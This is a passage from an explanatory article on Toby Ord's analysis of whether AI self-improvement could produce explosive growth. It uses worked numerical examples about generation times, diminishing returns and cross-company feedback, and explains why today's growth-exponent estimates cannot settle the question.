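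Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads, through its research, to a further gain 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Each company's own reproduction number is 0.6, which is below 1, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate for one company, like the one from Anthropic's figures, could leave out feedback across the industry.

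An equation such as k × A^r describes continuous improvement, but AI systems improve in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date. If a round can't be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into a year, so capability stays finite however large the gains are, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

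Progress can keep its pace despite shrinking gains if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough. Suppose the first round adds 1 to capability, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so that the total grows without limit. If the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year, and capability passes every finite level before the year is over. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, only finitely many are finished by any given date. Capability then stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by an enormous factor.

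Ord doesn't expect generation times to get near zero. In the first of these examples, the 30th round would last about 0.03 seconds, and capability would have reached only about 4. In practice, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. Rewriting a scaffold can take seconds, but a scaffold is a small part of the system, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

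A minimum length brings back diminishing returns over time. Here is the same example if no round can be shorter than a day:

| Year | Rounds completed | Capability added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 365 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 365 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 365 | 0.40 |

If each round of improvement yields less than the last, progress speeds up while the rounds are getting shorter and slows sharply once they can't get any shorter. If the gains don't shrink and the rounds have a fixed length, equal gains make capability rise in a straight line, and equal percentage gains make it rise exponentially.

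Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible. In that case, growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a faster exponential rate, and flatten out as capability approached some limit. This could still be extremely disruptive, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

### What today's measurements can't settle

Ord warns that we can't predict future growth by measuring the growth exponent now. Whether growth runs away depends on the returns at every later level of capability, and strong returns over one stretch can make up for weak returns over another. Suppose an AI system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, its capability would remain finite at every date, even though it would be natural to conclude from those three months that it was heading for infinity.

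Progress can speed up shortly before it stops completely. In the earlier example, each improvement adds 10% less than the one before and takes 20% less time. The system gains 65 points over its first ten improvements, which take about four and a half years, and by the tenth it is improving nearly three times as fast as at the start. But its total can never pass 100 points, and it would gain the remaining 35 in about half a year. Someone who measured only the speed of progress would not see the stop coming.

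Ord still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. But small differences near 1 lead to very different futures, and current estimates aren't precise enough to detect them. In Tadepalli's simulations, the median efficiency ratio was 1.07, and the median was 0.99 when using whichever ratio was lower. Taken literally, the first figure implies acceleration and the second a slowdown, but Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between them.
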